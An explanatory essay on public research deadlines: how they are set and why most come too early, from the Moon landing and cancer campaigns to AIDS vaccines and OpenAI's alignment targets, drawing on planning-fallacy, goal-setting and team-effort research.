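# Public deadlines in research missions and the cost of missing them

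## What a public research deadline is

A public deadline in research is a date, announced to outsiders, by which a government, institute or company intends to reach a stated result. The most famous one, for the Moon landing, was met. On May 25, 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the lunar surface on July 20, 1969, according to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*. In the summer of 1970, both houses of Congress unanimously adopted a resolution about cancer. As first introduced, it described the conquest of the disease as "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976", the two-hundredth anniversary of American independence (Rettig, 1977, *Cancer Crusade*). In 1976, cancer was still killing more than 300,000 Americans a year.

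Similar deadlines have followed, twice more for cancer, and also for Alzheimer's disease and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. The people who set them hope to speed up a research mission, which is an organized programme that directs research at one stated outcome. Critics say the deadlines mostly cause researchers to lose credibility and push them toward the wrong work.

The table below lists the eight main cases. A failed deadline is "missed" if the date passes without the result, "redefined" if the announcer rewords the target, and "dropped" if the effort ends before the date. In the rows on AI, "alignment" means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and "superintelligence" means AI much more capable than humans. These cases are well known and were not randomly sampled, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate.

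| Case | Announced | Due | Target | Outcome as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | May 1961 | End of 1969 | Land a man on the Moon and return him safely | Met in July 1969 |
| Conquest of cancer | 1970 | 1976 | Conquer cancer | Missed |
| National Cancer Institute challenge | 2003 | 2015 | Eliminate suffering and death from cancer | Missed |
| US Alzheimer's plan | 2012 | 2025 | Prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease | Missed |
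| Cancer Moonshot | 2022 | 2047 | Cut the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half | Not yet due |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | July 2023 | July 2027 | Solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence | Dropped in May 2024 |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | October 2025 | September 2026 | AI that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction | Met in September 2026 |
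| OpenAI's "AI researcher" | October 2025 | March 2028 | An automated AI researcher | Not yet due |

### The five parts of a deadline

A deadline that outsiders can hold someone to has five parts: an outcome, a date, a measure of success, a pledge of resources, and a person or body that answers for a miss. Kennedy's speech had nearly all of them. Anyone could see whether the outcome had happened, so it needed no separate measure. He told Congress that the effort would cost $531 million in fiscal year 1962 and an estimated seven to nine billion dollars more over the next five years, and that it would be better not to go at all than to go only half way. He was vaguer about who would answer for a failure. He acknowledged the "additional risk" of trying in full view of the world, but even after a full second term he would have left office in January 1969, eleven months before the deadline.

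Medical targets tend to define the outcome more loosely. The *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), the yearly plan of the US Department of Health and Human Services, lists its first goal as to "prevent and effectively treat" the disease by 2025. A page later the goal is to "prevent or effectively treat" it. Regulators have now approved two drugs aimed at slowing early Alzheimer's, which could generously be said to go some way toward meeting the second wording. They clearly don't meet the first, which requires prevention as well as treatment, and the department concedes that Alzheimer's "is not yet entirely preventable or treatable".

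Even the date can be unclear or change. Rettig writes that in March 1970 Senator Ralph Yarborough told the Senate that a panel of experts would recommend how to achieve cures for the major cancers by 1976. But according to the Cancer History Project's summary, the resolution that created the panel called for success "at the earliest possible time". The Cancer Letter (2005), a newsletter on cancer policy, reported that the National Cancer Institute, the US government's main cancer research agency, at one point committed itself to reaching its 2015 goal as early as 2010 and then backed off.

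There is something close to an official standard for measures of success. GAO's *National Alzheimer’s Project*, a June 2026 audit by the office that reviews federal programmes for Congress, says a near-term goal needs a performance measure, a quantitative target and a time frame. The auditors found that the health department had set no such goals for the Alzheimer's project as a whole. The 2022 Moonshot target comes much closer to the standard. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Sets Goal of Reducing Cancer Death Rate*, the administration committed to cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least 50 percent over 25 years. That rate is deaths per 100,000 people, recalculated to a fixed age mix so that an ageing population does not distort comparisons between years.

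If nobody sets the measure of progress beforehand, the announcer can pick one later. In 2005 the National Cancer Institute's director used survival rates to show the Senate progress toward a goal about deaths. The Cancer Letter reported that other researchers wanted progress judged by mortality. Survival rates can rise without a fall in mortality, because finding tumours earlier lengthens the time between diagnosis and death even if patients die on the same day they otherwise would have.

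It also matters who measures the result. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) defined solving the problem to include convincing the machine learning and safety community that the team had solved it, which made outsiders the judges. For the research intern, OpenAI used its own measurements, described in *Research acceleration* (2026).

Resources are the easiest part of a public deadline to check, but they are sometimes left unspecified or not delivered. The Obama administration's draft of the Alzheimer's goal set the 2025 date without detailing how to fund the research (Associated Press, 2012). OpenAI did give a figure for Superalignment, 20% of the compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems) it had secured by July 2023. But Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team never received anything close to that share.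 One of them said that nobody had settled how to calculate it.

Rettig concluded that everyone could benefit from the 1976 resolution and that no one had to accept responsibility if the deadline was missed.

### Forecast, goal and promise

Outsiders can take the same date as a forecast, which is what someone expects, a goal, which is what they aim for, or a promise, which is what they agree to answer for. In the National Cancer Institute's *Eliminating Suffering and Death from Cancer by 2015* (2003), Andrew von Eschenbach, then the institute's director, wrote of his 2015 target, "This challenge goal is not a promise". He described it as a call to do what was possible and did not claim that success was certain. A few lines earlier, though, he had written that "where previously we have failed, we can now succeed", which sounds much more like a forecast.

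Whether a deadline is a forecast, a goal or a promise changes what missing it means. A failed forecast shows that the forecaster judged badly. Someone can miss a goal without being at fault if the goal was reasonable and the work honest. Someone who breaks a promise owes an explanation.

The way people describe a date can also change over time. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by the following September, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He worded this as a forecast, and The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction". But Altman also described them as the core thrust of OpenAI's research programme, and by September 2026 the company was reporting that it had reached a goal. The description of the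 1976 date has changed even more. Congress adopted a statement of its own sentiment, but The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* recalls that the most optimistic boosters "had promised the cure" by the Bicentennial. An organization that doesn't specify whether a date is a goal or a forecast can call it a goal if it is met and a mistaken forecast if it is missed.

A single announcement can also mix the categories. OpenAI said it was "not guaranteed to succeed" in meeting its four-year alignment target, which makes the target a goal. It also said it was dedicating compute to the work. Because OpenAI controlled that compute, this pledge was much closer to a promise, and scientific difficulty cannot excuse a shortfall.

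### Why research is not construction

A builder who agrees to finish a bridge by a given date knows that bridges of that kind can be built. The builder can list the tasks, estimate each one and add some slack, though the job may still run late. A research team often cannot list its tasks in advance, because each step depends on the results of the previous one. Its whole approach may also rest on a mistaken idea. Feasibility risk is the chance that the chosen approach cannot reach the result, however long the team works.

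The chance of meeting a research deadline is *p* × *F*(*T*), where *p* is the probability that the approach can work at all and *F*(*T*) is the probability that the team finishes by date *T* if the approach can work. If *p* is 0.4 and *F*(*T*) is 0.5, the team has a 20% chance. Postponing the date, or hiring more people to do the same work, can push *F*(*T*) toward 1, but the overall chance never rises above 40%. For a bridge, *p* is practically 1, so meeting the deadline depends almost entirely on time and money.

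Money can reduce feasibility risk if it pays for different approaches side by side. Kennedy asked for something like this when he proposed developing liquid-fuel and solid-fuel boosters together "until certain which is superior". If three independent approaches each have a 40% chance of being workable, there is about a 78% chance that at least one is. This calculation fails if all three depend on the same missing piece of knowledge.

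Much of the disagreement over cancer deadlines is about how large *p* was. A campaign paper, *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, noted that drugs could already treat four or five minor forms of the disease, and argued that the United States had succeeded in atomic energy and in space once it set a national goal and funded it adequately. In *Shooting for the Moon*, Aberlin quotes Presidents Richard Nixon and Barack Obama making the same comparison 45 years apart. Craig Thompson, while president of the New York cancer centre MSK, objected that the Moon landing was mainly a feat of engineering, and that NASA had "all the necessary physics knowledge in hand" when it planned the missions. In his view, the campaigners treated a success with low feasibility risk as evidence about a problem where the risk was high.

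Nixon himself was more careful when he asked for the money. In his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, he told Americans to "put on the armor of patience" for a wait of unknown length. OpenAI, by contrast, said it aimed to solve superintelligence alignment in four years, and wrote in the same announcement that this needed new scientific breakthroughs.

### Three claims to test

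Supporters of public deadlines claim that a date raises effort and money. GAO reports that Alzheimer's research funding from the National Institutes of Health rose from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024, and the government announced its 2025 deadline in 2012. The deadline may not have caused the increase, because Congress had already passed a law on Alzheimer's and the number of patients was growing. To credit the deadline, one would have to show that funding rose faster than it did for comparable diseases with active campaigners and no deadline. Effort would have to be measured separately, since a larger budget does not prove that anyone worked harder or better.

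Critics claim that misses damage credibility. If so, trust or funding should fall further after a missed date than it would have otherwise. Complaints from experts are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of what the public or Congress came to believe. The Cancer Letter (2005) reported objections to the 2015 goal from scientists and patient advocates, and cancer centre directors wanted a blueprint for progress that was "honest". Harold Varmus, who later ran the National Cancer Institute, said that the 2015 claim was not based on reality, according to Big Think. The 2005 complaints came ten years before the deadline, so an implausible deadline may damage its author's credibility as soon as it is announced, whether or not it is later missed.

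The remaining claim is that deadlines distort the choice of research. MIT Technology Review's *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (2012) describes how Kennedy's challenge upset NASA's original plan to proceed in steps over several generations. The historian Thomas Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, argued that NASA chose "to meet arbitrary deadlines by rushing special-purpose hardware" when it could have got more science out of the missions. Missions are meant to redirect research, so a change of direction does not prove distortion. The critic has to show that researchers dropped work that would have produced more, and that they did so because they could not finish it in time. Kennedy did acknowledge part of this risk to Congress, warning that the Moon programme might divert scientists, engineers and materials from other important activities "where they are already thinly spread".

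## How the dates are chosen and why most come too early

A research deadline can come from the calendar, from an insider's estimate, or from competition for funding, which favours whoever promises the result soonest. Often it comes from more than one of these.

Calendar dates are the easiest to recognize. Kennedy chose the end of a decade, the cancer campaigners chose the Bicentennial, and the later targets for cancer and Alzheimer's fell on the round years 2015 and 2025. People remember such dates easily, but a country's birthday has nothing to do with how hard a disease is to cure. Terms of office matter too. In the White House's *Commencement Address by the President at Morgan State University* (1997), Bill Clinton mentioned two dates. His administration would connect every classroom and library to the internet by 2000, while he was still president. He also called for an AIDS vaccine within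 ten years, which meant May 2007, more than six years after he would leave office. Wiring schools carries almost no feasibility risk, so it made sense to give it the nearer date, but the result was that Clinton would be in office to answer only for the easier target. (Need can set a date as well: OpenAI's four-year alignment goal would have been of little use if superintelligence had arrived first.)

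An official who wants a better date than a round number can ask a scientist in the field. That scientist knows the work best, but has usually picked the approach and believes in it.

### The planning fallacy

People tend to be confident that their own project will go to plan, even when they know that most similar projects have run late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured it in 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all in the last semester of an honours thesis course. An interviewer telephoned the students and asked them to predict, as accurately as they could, when they would hand in their thesis. The interviewer also asked when they would hand it in if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis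 arrived.

On average, the students predicted they would finish in 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 11 of the 37 finished by the date they had called most accurate. Even their worst-case dates, which averaged 48.6 days away, were too early for more than half of them. These averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Although the predictions were usually too early, students who named later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77.

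In later experiments, Buehler and his co-authors asked students to think aloud while predicting. The students mostly talked through the steps ahead and rarely mentioned how long earlier work had taken. When they explained past lateness, they tended to blame outside events that seemed unlikely to happen again. The bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience to the new prediction. Observers who predicted when someone else would finish guessed too late instead. An official who wants a realistic date might therefore do better to ask a scientist outside the project and to find out how long comparable efforts have taken.

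*Backward planning*, a later paper, reports that other researchers have since found the same underestimate in many personal, academic and work tasks. But almost any student can finish a thesis, whereas a research mission may be trying to do something impossible. The Waterloo students overran by about 64%. At that rate, a vaccine team that promised a result in two years would need a little over three. The search for an AIDS vaccine has now lasted more than forty years, so most of the delay must have some other cause.

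### Optimism and money

The students gained nothing by naming an early date, but scientists who need funding might. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large construction projects may deliberately understate time and cost to win political approval. In *New Study*, a Los Angeles Times column on stem cells, Hiltzik (2015) argued that researchers quickly learn that optimism sells when billions of dollars are at stake.

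Funders can end up with deadlines that are too early even if every applicant is honest. Suppose a project will take ten years, and five teams each make an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between five and fifteen years. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the five will average about 6.7 years. A funder who picks the team with the shortest schedule will announce a deadline that is, on average, more than three years too early.

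In *Stem cell hype* (2015), Kalina Kamenova and Timothy Caulfield of the University of Alberta examined how major daily newspapers in Canada, the United States and Britain covered the development of stem-cell therapies between 2010 and 2013. Optimistic outlooks outnumbered pessimistic ones by more than five to one, according to Shanks's *Hype, Money and Stem Cells* (2015). About 70% of the time, the coverage implied that a treatment would be available in five to ten years, according to EuroStemCell's *Stem cell research*. Kamenova told Medical Xpress (2015) that a new drug takes 12 years on average to get from the laboratory to the market, and that few of the drugs that enter preclinical testing reach human trials.

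Some of those therapies may already have been in trials, and for them ten years or less could have been reasonable. The 12-year average, on the other hand, covers only drugs that reached the market, so it leaves out the large chance that a typical laboratory finding never becomes a treatment. Newspaper coverage also can't show who was responsible for the early dates. Hiltzik, describing the study, attributed much of the problem to researchers who gave journalists unrealistic timelines, but journalists also choose whom to quote.

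### The chance of success by a given date

To put numbers on *p* × *F*(*T*), a simple model assumes that a workable approach succeeds at a constant rate *λ* a year, so that the average wait is 1/*λ* years. The chance of still waiting after *T* years is then e^(−λT), and the chance of success by year *T* is

*p*(1 − e^(−λT)).

If an approach has an even chance of working (*p* = 0.5) and success would take ten years on average (*λ* = 0.1), the chance of meeting a five-year deadline is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.5)), or about 20%. The team will probably miss the deadline, even though its approach is as likely to work as not.

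Out of 1,000 such projects, 500 would rest on an approach that works, and 197 of those would succeed within five years. The other 803 projects would miss the deadline, including 303 that have a workable approach but need more time. A miss therefore lowers the probability that the approach works from 50% to about 38%. This is a real drop, but it does not come close to showing that the goal is impossible. The table gives the same calculation for other deadlines.

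| Deadline | Chance of success in time | Belief that the approach works, after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9% | 45% |
| 5 years | 20% | 38% |
| 10 years | 32% | 27% |
| 20 years | 43% | 12% |

Missing a very early deadline is weak evidence about the science, because the team would probably have missed it anyway. It may be better evidence about the person who chose the date. A team that misses a five-year deadline and then announces another has a lower chance of meeting the second, about 15% compared with 20% for the first.

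Even a promising approach may need a distant date. If *p* is 0.8 and *λ* is still 0.1, the team needs nearly ten years for an even chance of success.

The weakest part of the model is its constant rate, which makes success as likely in the first year as in the tenth. A vaccine needs years of trials, so an early success is close to impossible. For short deadlines the model therefore overstates both the chance of success and how much a miss should change anyone's mind. In practice nobody knows *λ* either, and a long run of misses could mean that the approach is hopeless or merely slow.

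### The AIDS vaccine dates

On April 23, 1984, US health secretary Margaret Heckler announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV, and a way to produce the virus in bulk. She hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years", according to her statement, which a senior official in her department sent to colleagues (McGinnis, 1984).

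Heckler explained where the two years came from in a 2006 interview, Frontline's *Margaret Heckler*. She had asked her department's leaders when a vaccine would be available, and they said they didn't know. She then asked Robert Gallo, the virologist whose laboratory had identified the virus, and he said two years. The leaders' answer was better, but only Gallo's included a date. Heckler later called the date "totally incorrect" and said nobody had known how difficult the virus's replication would prove.

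The target also became more ambitious in later accounts. Heckler's prepared text expressed a hope about testing. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a government paper from the same day, said more firmly that a vaccine "should be ready for clinical testing" within two years. A timeline in the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* describes a hope that a vaccine could be *produced* in two years. Some of the confusion may have begun at the press conference, since Heckler remembered being asked when a vaccine would be available. The science journalist Judith Randal doubted the claim at the time, in a column that MIT Technology Review later revisited.

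Ten years after the announcement, researchers had run small vaccine trials, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had turned down a field trial of the first candidate ready for one because the evidence that it worked was too uncertain. *Stalled vaccine effort gets new boost in U.S.*, a trade report from July 1997, describes this history and experts' views of Clinton's new date. In it, David Baltimore, who chaired the NIH committee on AIDS vaccine research, says that researchers could take at least ten years to develop a vaccine and several more to make it available. Clinton's ten-year deadline was therefore the shortest time that Baltimore thought likely.

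Clinton modelled his goal on Kennedy's. He told the graduates that there were "no guarantees", but also that the question was now when a vaccine would come, not whether. The second claim amounts to setting *p* to 1 in the model, so someone who believed it could miss any number of deadlines without doubting that the approach worked. Baltimore was much less sure. He said that almost nobody's immune system defeats HIV, so researchers had no natural immunity to copy and were trying to design something "dramatically better than nature". He added that they had spent years working with laboratory strains that antibodies neutralize far more easily than the strains infecting people.

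Baltimore also said that money was not the problem, and put vaccine spending under the initiative at $150 million a year. The Pink Sheet's *AIDS Vaccine Research Center to Be Formed at NIH, Clinton Announces* reported that the new centre had no separate funds and that NIH was to assemble it from parts of two existing institutes. There was still an argument for an ambitious date. Jonathan Mann, who directed an AIDS centre at Harvard, complained in the same 1997 report that a perception of pessimism had paralysed the global effort. He wanted field trials to start, even of partly effective vaccines.

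The large trials began the next year. VAX004 enrolled about 5,400 people in North America and Europe between 1998 and 2003, and VAX003 tested a similar vaccine on people in Thailand who injected drugs. Both vaccines used a protein from HIV's outer envelope, and infection rates in the vaccine and placebo groups were essentially the same, according to *Progress and Recent Developments in HIV Vaccine Research*. Two further trials, STEP and Phambili, tested a vaccine meant to train the immune system's T cells instead. It also failed, and in STEP it increased infections among uncircumcised men who already had immunity to the virus used to deliver it, according to *Clinical immunogenicity assessment of HIV/AIDS vaccines*.

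Clinton's date passed in May 2007 without a vaccine. Two years later, results from the RV144 trial in Thailand showed that vaccinated people became infected at a rate 31.2% lower than people given a placebo. Protection started at around 60% and faded within a year. RV144 is still the only human efficacy trial of an HIV vaccine with a significant positive result, according to aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026). Researchers then tested a closely related vaccine in South Africa and stopped the trial in 2020 because the vaccine wasn't working.

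By December 2026, more than 42 years had passed since Heckler's announcement. If the average wait for a workable vaccine were ten years (*λ* = 0.1 in the model), an initial 50% belief that a vaccine is possible would have fallen below 2%. If the average wait were fifty years, the belief would still be about 30%. Time alone can't settle which is closer to the truth, but experiments can help. *A Population-Based HIV Vaccine Efficacy Trial Design* (Janes, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which researchers infused volunteers with a broadly neutralizing antibody, one that blocks many strains of HIV, and showed that such antibodies can prevent infection. Most of the viruses circulating in those trials resisted that antibody, so a vaccine will probably have to produce several kinds.

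In July 2026, researchers reported in Nature that an HIV vaccine had produced broadly neutralizing antibodies in primates (IAVI, *Vaccination induces HIV bnAbs in primates, bolstering germline-targeting strategy*, 2026). About 44% of the macaques made them (Pandey, *Experimental HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study*). In small human trials of another candidate, nearly all participants developed precursors of these antibodies, and booster shots improved them in some people. However, no vaccine has yet brought the antibodies to maturity in humans, and some experimental schedules use ten or more different ingredients (Zhang, *攻坚40余年，HIV疫苗研发终见曙光*, China's Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

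Janes and colleagues expect the next efficacy trial to be five or more years away. One version of their design needs 10,067 participants and about 30 months. On that timeline, the first result would come in 2034 at the earliest, fifty years after Heckler's announcement, and regulators would want another trial before approving a vaccine. Even that schedule depends on funding. Positively Aware's *HIV advocates sound alarm as NIH hits ‘pause’* reported that by October 2026, NIH had told four HIV research networks, including the one that runs vaccine trials, to pause some new studies. The pause applied to studies that had not enrolled anyone and could not finish by November 30, 2027, when the networks' current funding expires.

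## Whether deadlines make researchers work harder

Announcing a deadline that is much too early could still be worthwhile if it makes people work harder. For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence that deadlines have this effect was Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002). The journal Psychological Science retracted the paper on September 2, 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs* (2026).

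### The retracted experiments

In the first of the paper's two main experiments, 99 professionals on an executive course at MIT had to write three short papers. One section of the course had evenly spaced due dates, and students in the other section chose their own. The section with imposed dates ended with an average grade of 88.8, against 85.8 for the other. In the second experiment, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three documents, each containing 100 errors. Those with a deadline every week supposedly corrected an average of 136.1 errors, against 71.1 for those with a single deadline at the end.

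Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), three behavioural scientists who check published data, examined the proofreading spreadsheet in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*. In the single-deadline group, 18 of the 20 participants had a "twin" who had corrected exactly the same number of errors in each of the three documents. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, the same team showed that 13 final grades in the course data did not fit the formula behind the rest, and that 12 of those 13 discrepancies favoured the original paper's hypothesis. They concluded that someone had tampered with both datasets. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, found the evidence convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper. Ariely (2026) wrote in *An Update* that neither his records nor his memory was sufficient to answer the questions about the data.

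The economists Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading experiment in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, with 124 participants and double the pay. They found no detectable effect of deadlines on errors corrected, days late or earnings. A nearly identical run with 120 people a year earlier had given the same result. However, they had based their sample size on the original data, which showed an implausibly large effect. With about 40 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

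Two other experiments suggest that extra deadlines can do harm. Hyndman and Bisin describe a study by Burger and colleagues (2011), who offered people $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60% of participants succeeded when they had only the final deadline, compared with about 40% when they also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. In an earlier experiment, Bisin and Hyndman found that people with strict deadlines put the work off, misjudged how hard it would be and ran out of time, much as the planning fallacy would predict.

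In all these experiments, even the people without extra deadlines had a final due date. The results are therefore better evidence about whether a project needs milestones than about whether it needs a deadline at all.

### One week, one month or no date

In *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) wrote to 3,276 people chosen at random from New Zealand's electoral roll, asking them to complete a five-minute online survey. The researchers would give $10 to charity for each completed survey. A third of the letters set a deadline of about a week, a third set one of about a month, and the rest set none.

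The letters with no deadline drew the most responses, and those with a one-month deadline drew the fewest. Almost half of all responses came within three days. The researchers think that a month gave people permission to put the survey off, and that they then forgot about it. In an older experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, which Knowles and colleagues also describe, shorter deadlines instead brought more responses. Students were offered $5 to return a long questionnaire, and 60% did so with a five-day deadline, 42% with three weeks and 25% with no deadline.

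In both experiments, a short deadline worked better than a longer one, but their results for having no deadline conflicted. Neither experiment is much evidence about research, because scientists on a mission are unlikely to forget what they are working on.

In an experiment, Chetty and colleagues (2014) gave some academic referees four weeks to review a paper and others six. The four-week group finished sooner and agreed with the editor's eventual decision about as often. This suggests that a deadline can speed up researchers without an obvious loss of quality, at least when they already know how to do the job. *Understanding the Use and Potential Effects of a No-Deadlines Approach* (Fox, Chandler and colleagues, 2022) reviews dozens of experiments, including this one.

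### What happened when the NSF dropped its deadlines

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, has tested removing deadlines on a much larger scale. In 2015 it dropped the twice-yearly proposal deadlines in four earth-science programmes and let scientists apply at any time. The programmes received 804 proposals in 2014. In the 11 months from April 2015 they received 327, according to *Experiment shows eliminating deadlines dramatically reduces submissions* (2016).

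Other NSF programmes also dropped their deadlines. The agency commissioned Fox and colleagues to study the change, and they found that demand fell by between 35% and 63%. They rated the evidence that the change had caused these falls as weak, because the NSF's own analyses mostly compared the same programmes before and after. For example, the University of Houston reports that demand in the agency's biology programmes fell by half between 2011 and 2020, but the main biology programmes kept their deadlines until 2018.

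Fesler and Fox (2022), in *No-Deadlines Synthetic Control and Exploratory Outcomes Analysis*, estimated how removing deadlines affected the number of proposals submitted to two polar research programmes. They compared these programmes with a weighted mix of other geoscience programmes that had kept their deadlines, choosing the weights so that the mix closely tracked the polar programmes in the years before the change. After the deadlines were removed, the polar programmes received 123 to 128 fewer proposals than the weighted mix. Fesler and Fox call the result exploratory and warn against applying it to other programmes.

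Deadlines probably lead scientists to submit more proposals, but they may not lead to more or better research. After the deadlines ended, reviewers' ratings moved in different directions. In engineering, the share of proposals rated exceptional rose from 13% to 15%. In biology, the share in the top category fell from about 29% to 22% in two years. If the proposals that scientists stopped submitting had mostly been rushed and weak, average quality should have risen in both fields.

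Working harder for a deadline also takes time away from other things. In a survey of 215 applicants to Australia's main medical research funder, which had one deadline a year, 87% said grant writing always took priority over personal commitments, and 88% said they cut back their holidays for it. Grant writing probably took time from research too. The NSF seems content with fewer proposals. Its main call for geoscience proposals, *Geosciences Research* (2026), still had no deadline in August 2026.

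### Time pressure and creative work

Counts of proposals or reviews measure how much people produce, but a research mission also needs new ideas. Teresa Amabile and colleagues (2002) asked 177 employees on projects that required creativity to keep a daily work diary over 30 weeks. People who reported more time pressure worked longer hours. In IT World Canada's *Beating the clock*, Amabile says they also listed more work done, and suggests that managers confuse this productivity with creativity. Employees described less creative thinking in the days after a high-pressure day, and the drop was largest after the most pressured days.

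Fox and colleagues point out that the analysis did not account for how creative people had been on the first day. It also compared people with different jobs, and a job can affect both how rushed someone is and how much room they have for ideas. But a separate study of 395 employees found that those under more time pressure generated more ideas, according to their own and their supervisors' ratings. The diaries are better evidence that pressure lengthens the working day than that it makes people less creative.

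However, Amabile also found that people were more likely to stay creative under pressure if they felt they were on a mission, for instance because a rival was about to launch the same product or a customer was desperate, according to Quartz's *Arbitrary deadlines are the enemy of creativity, according to Harvard research*. The race with the Soviet Union may have given Kennedy's deadline this kind of urgency. The Bicentennial seems less likely to have done so for cancer researchers, whose dying patients already gave them a sense of mission.

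### Goals and their side effects

The evidence that goals improve performance is much stronger than the evidence that deadlines do. In 1990, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than when simply told to do their best. The effect is largest for simple tasks, but Fox and colleagues report that it remains substantial for complex ones, including the work of scientists and engineers in research and development.

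Goals of this kind focus people's attention and make them try harder and persist for longer. The goals stop helping once people reach the limit of their ability. In a research mission, that limit may be the extent of what anyone knows how to do.

Publicity may add to the effect, because people who fall short of a specific, public goal find it harder to quietly lower than a private or vague one. By this reasoning, a promise to halve a death rate should motivate people more than a promise to conquer cancer, because the announcer can redefine "conquer".

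Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues replied to this research in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), arguing that specific goals can make people neglect whatever the goal leaves out, take bigger risks and cheat. One of their examples was the Pinto, a car that Ford's Lee Iacocca wanted on sale in 1970, weighing under 2,000 pounds and costing under $2,000. To meet the schedule, managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the car turned out to be prone to catching fire when hit from behind.

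Locke and Latham answered that their critics relied on anecdotes and had ignored decades of controlled studies. The Pinto case can't show how often goals do this kind of damage. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a goal that improves performance on what it specifies can also make people neglect everything else. For a research mission, a lot depends on whether the target specifies the right thing.

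### Why team members wait for each other

All this evidence concerns people who are responsible for their own output. In a team, each member can also hope that someone else will do the work. *Collaborating* (2011), by the economists Alessandro Bonatti and Johannes Hörner, models this and gives a reason why a deadline might help.

Suppose two researchers share a project, and *p* is again the probability that its approach can work. If it can, more total effort makes a breakthrough more likely. Both gain equally from a breakthrough, whoever makes it, but each bears the burden of their own effort and neither can see how hard the other is working.

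As long as nothing succeeds, both become more pessimistic. Over a short time *dt*, the chance of a breakthrough is *p* × total effort × *dt*. If none comes, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) lowers *p* at the rate

*dp*/*dt* = −*p*(1 − *p*) × total effort.

Each researcher then has to decide whether to do an hour's work now or later. Waiting delays the possible reward, which is a cost. But the partner might succeed in the meantime, and then the hour's work is no longer necessary. If the partner is working hard, it pays to wait, and if the partner is doing little, it pays to start at once. Effort settles at the level where the cost and the benefit of waiting are equal:

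*r*(*p* − *c*) = *p* × *u* × *c*.

The left side is the loss from delay, where *r* is the rate at which the researchers discount the future and *c* is the cost of a year's full-time work as a share of the reward. The right side is the saving if the partner, who works at a fraction *u* of full time, succeeds first.

Suppose *p* starts at 0.5, *c* is 0.25, *r* is 10% a year, and one person working full time on a workable approach would need a year on average. The formula gives *u* = 0.2, so each researcher spends only a fifth of their time on the project. As *p* falls, they work less and less but never quite stop. The table compares this with two other arrangements.

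| Arrangement | Effort from each researcher | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 20% of full time at first, then steadily less | 15% after one year, 29% after about three years and five months, never more than 33% |
| The project ends after just over five months | Full time throughout | 29% |
| The two act as one person and count both rewards | Full time for just under a year | 43% |

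With a deadline of about five months, the two partners are as likely to succeed as they would be after almost three and a half years without one. Near the deadline, neither gains by waiting for the other to succeed, because too little time is left. In this example, five months is also about the longest deadline that keeps both working full time from the start. With a later deadline, they would start slowly and speed up only toward the end.

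The deadline lowers the chance of ever succeeding from 33% to 29%, because the two researchers must stop while the project is still worth some effort. After accounting for their effort, the researchers themselves are only about 1% better off. Most of the benefit goes to people outside the team who want the result soon.

Researchers put off more work when more people join. If a third researcher joins on the same terms, each starts at 10% of full time, and their combined effort at the start falls from 40% of one full-time job to 30%.

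### From a small team to a national programme

The deadline in this model works only if the project ends when the deadline passes. After five months, the researchers still think there is a 29% chance that the approach is workable, enough to justify some further work. If they expect an extension, they can gain by waiting again, so they will work slowly from the beginning. National research programmes almost always get an extension. Cancer research did not stop in 1976, and the search for an AIDS vaccine continued after both Heckler's date and Clinton's. A scientist who foresees this has little reason to treat the public date as the last chance to succeed.

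Scientists in a national programme may also wait for each other less than the model predicts. The model's two researchers share the reward equally, but in most of science the credit goes to whoever publishes first. A laboratory that waits for a rival to find the vaccine loses that credit, so competition already discourages some of the waiting that a deadline discourages in Bonatti and Hörner's model. The model fits a team within a single company better, particularly one whose members all own shares and whose managers can end the project.

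The effect of a deadline also depends on how far away it is. The experiments used deadlines of days or weeks, while public deadlines for research are often years away, and people tend to concentrate their effort near the end. Fox and colleagues describe an experiment that offered Indian farmers a bonus for reaching a savings target within six months. The farmers were four times more likely to open a bank account if the six months ended in December than in January, apparently because a date in the next calendar year felt too remote to act on. The Moonshot's 2047 date is much further away for a researcher in 2026, and the next grant renewal is probably a much stronger incentive.

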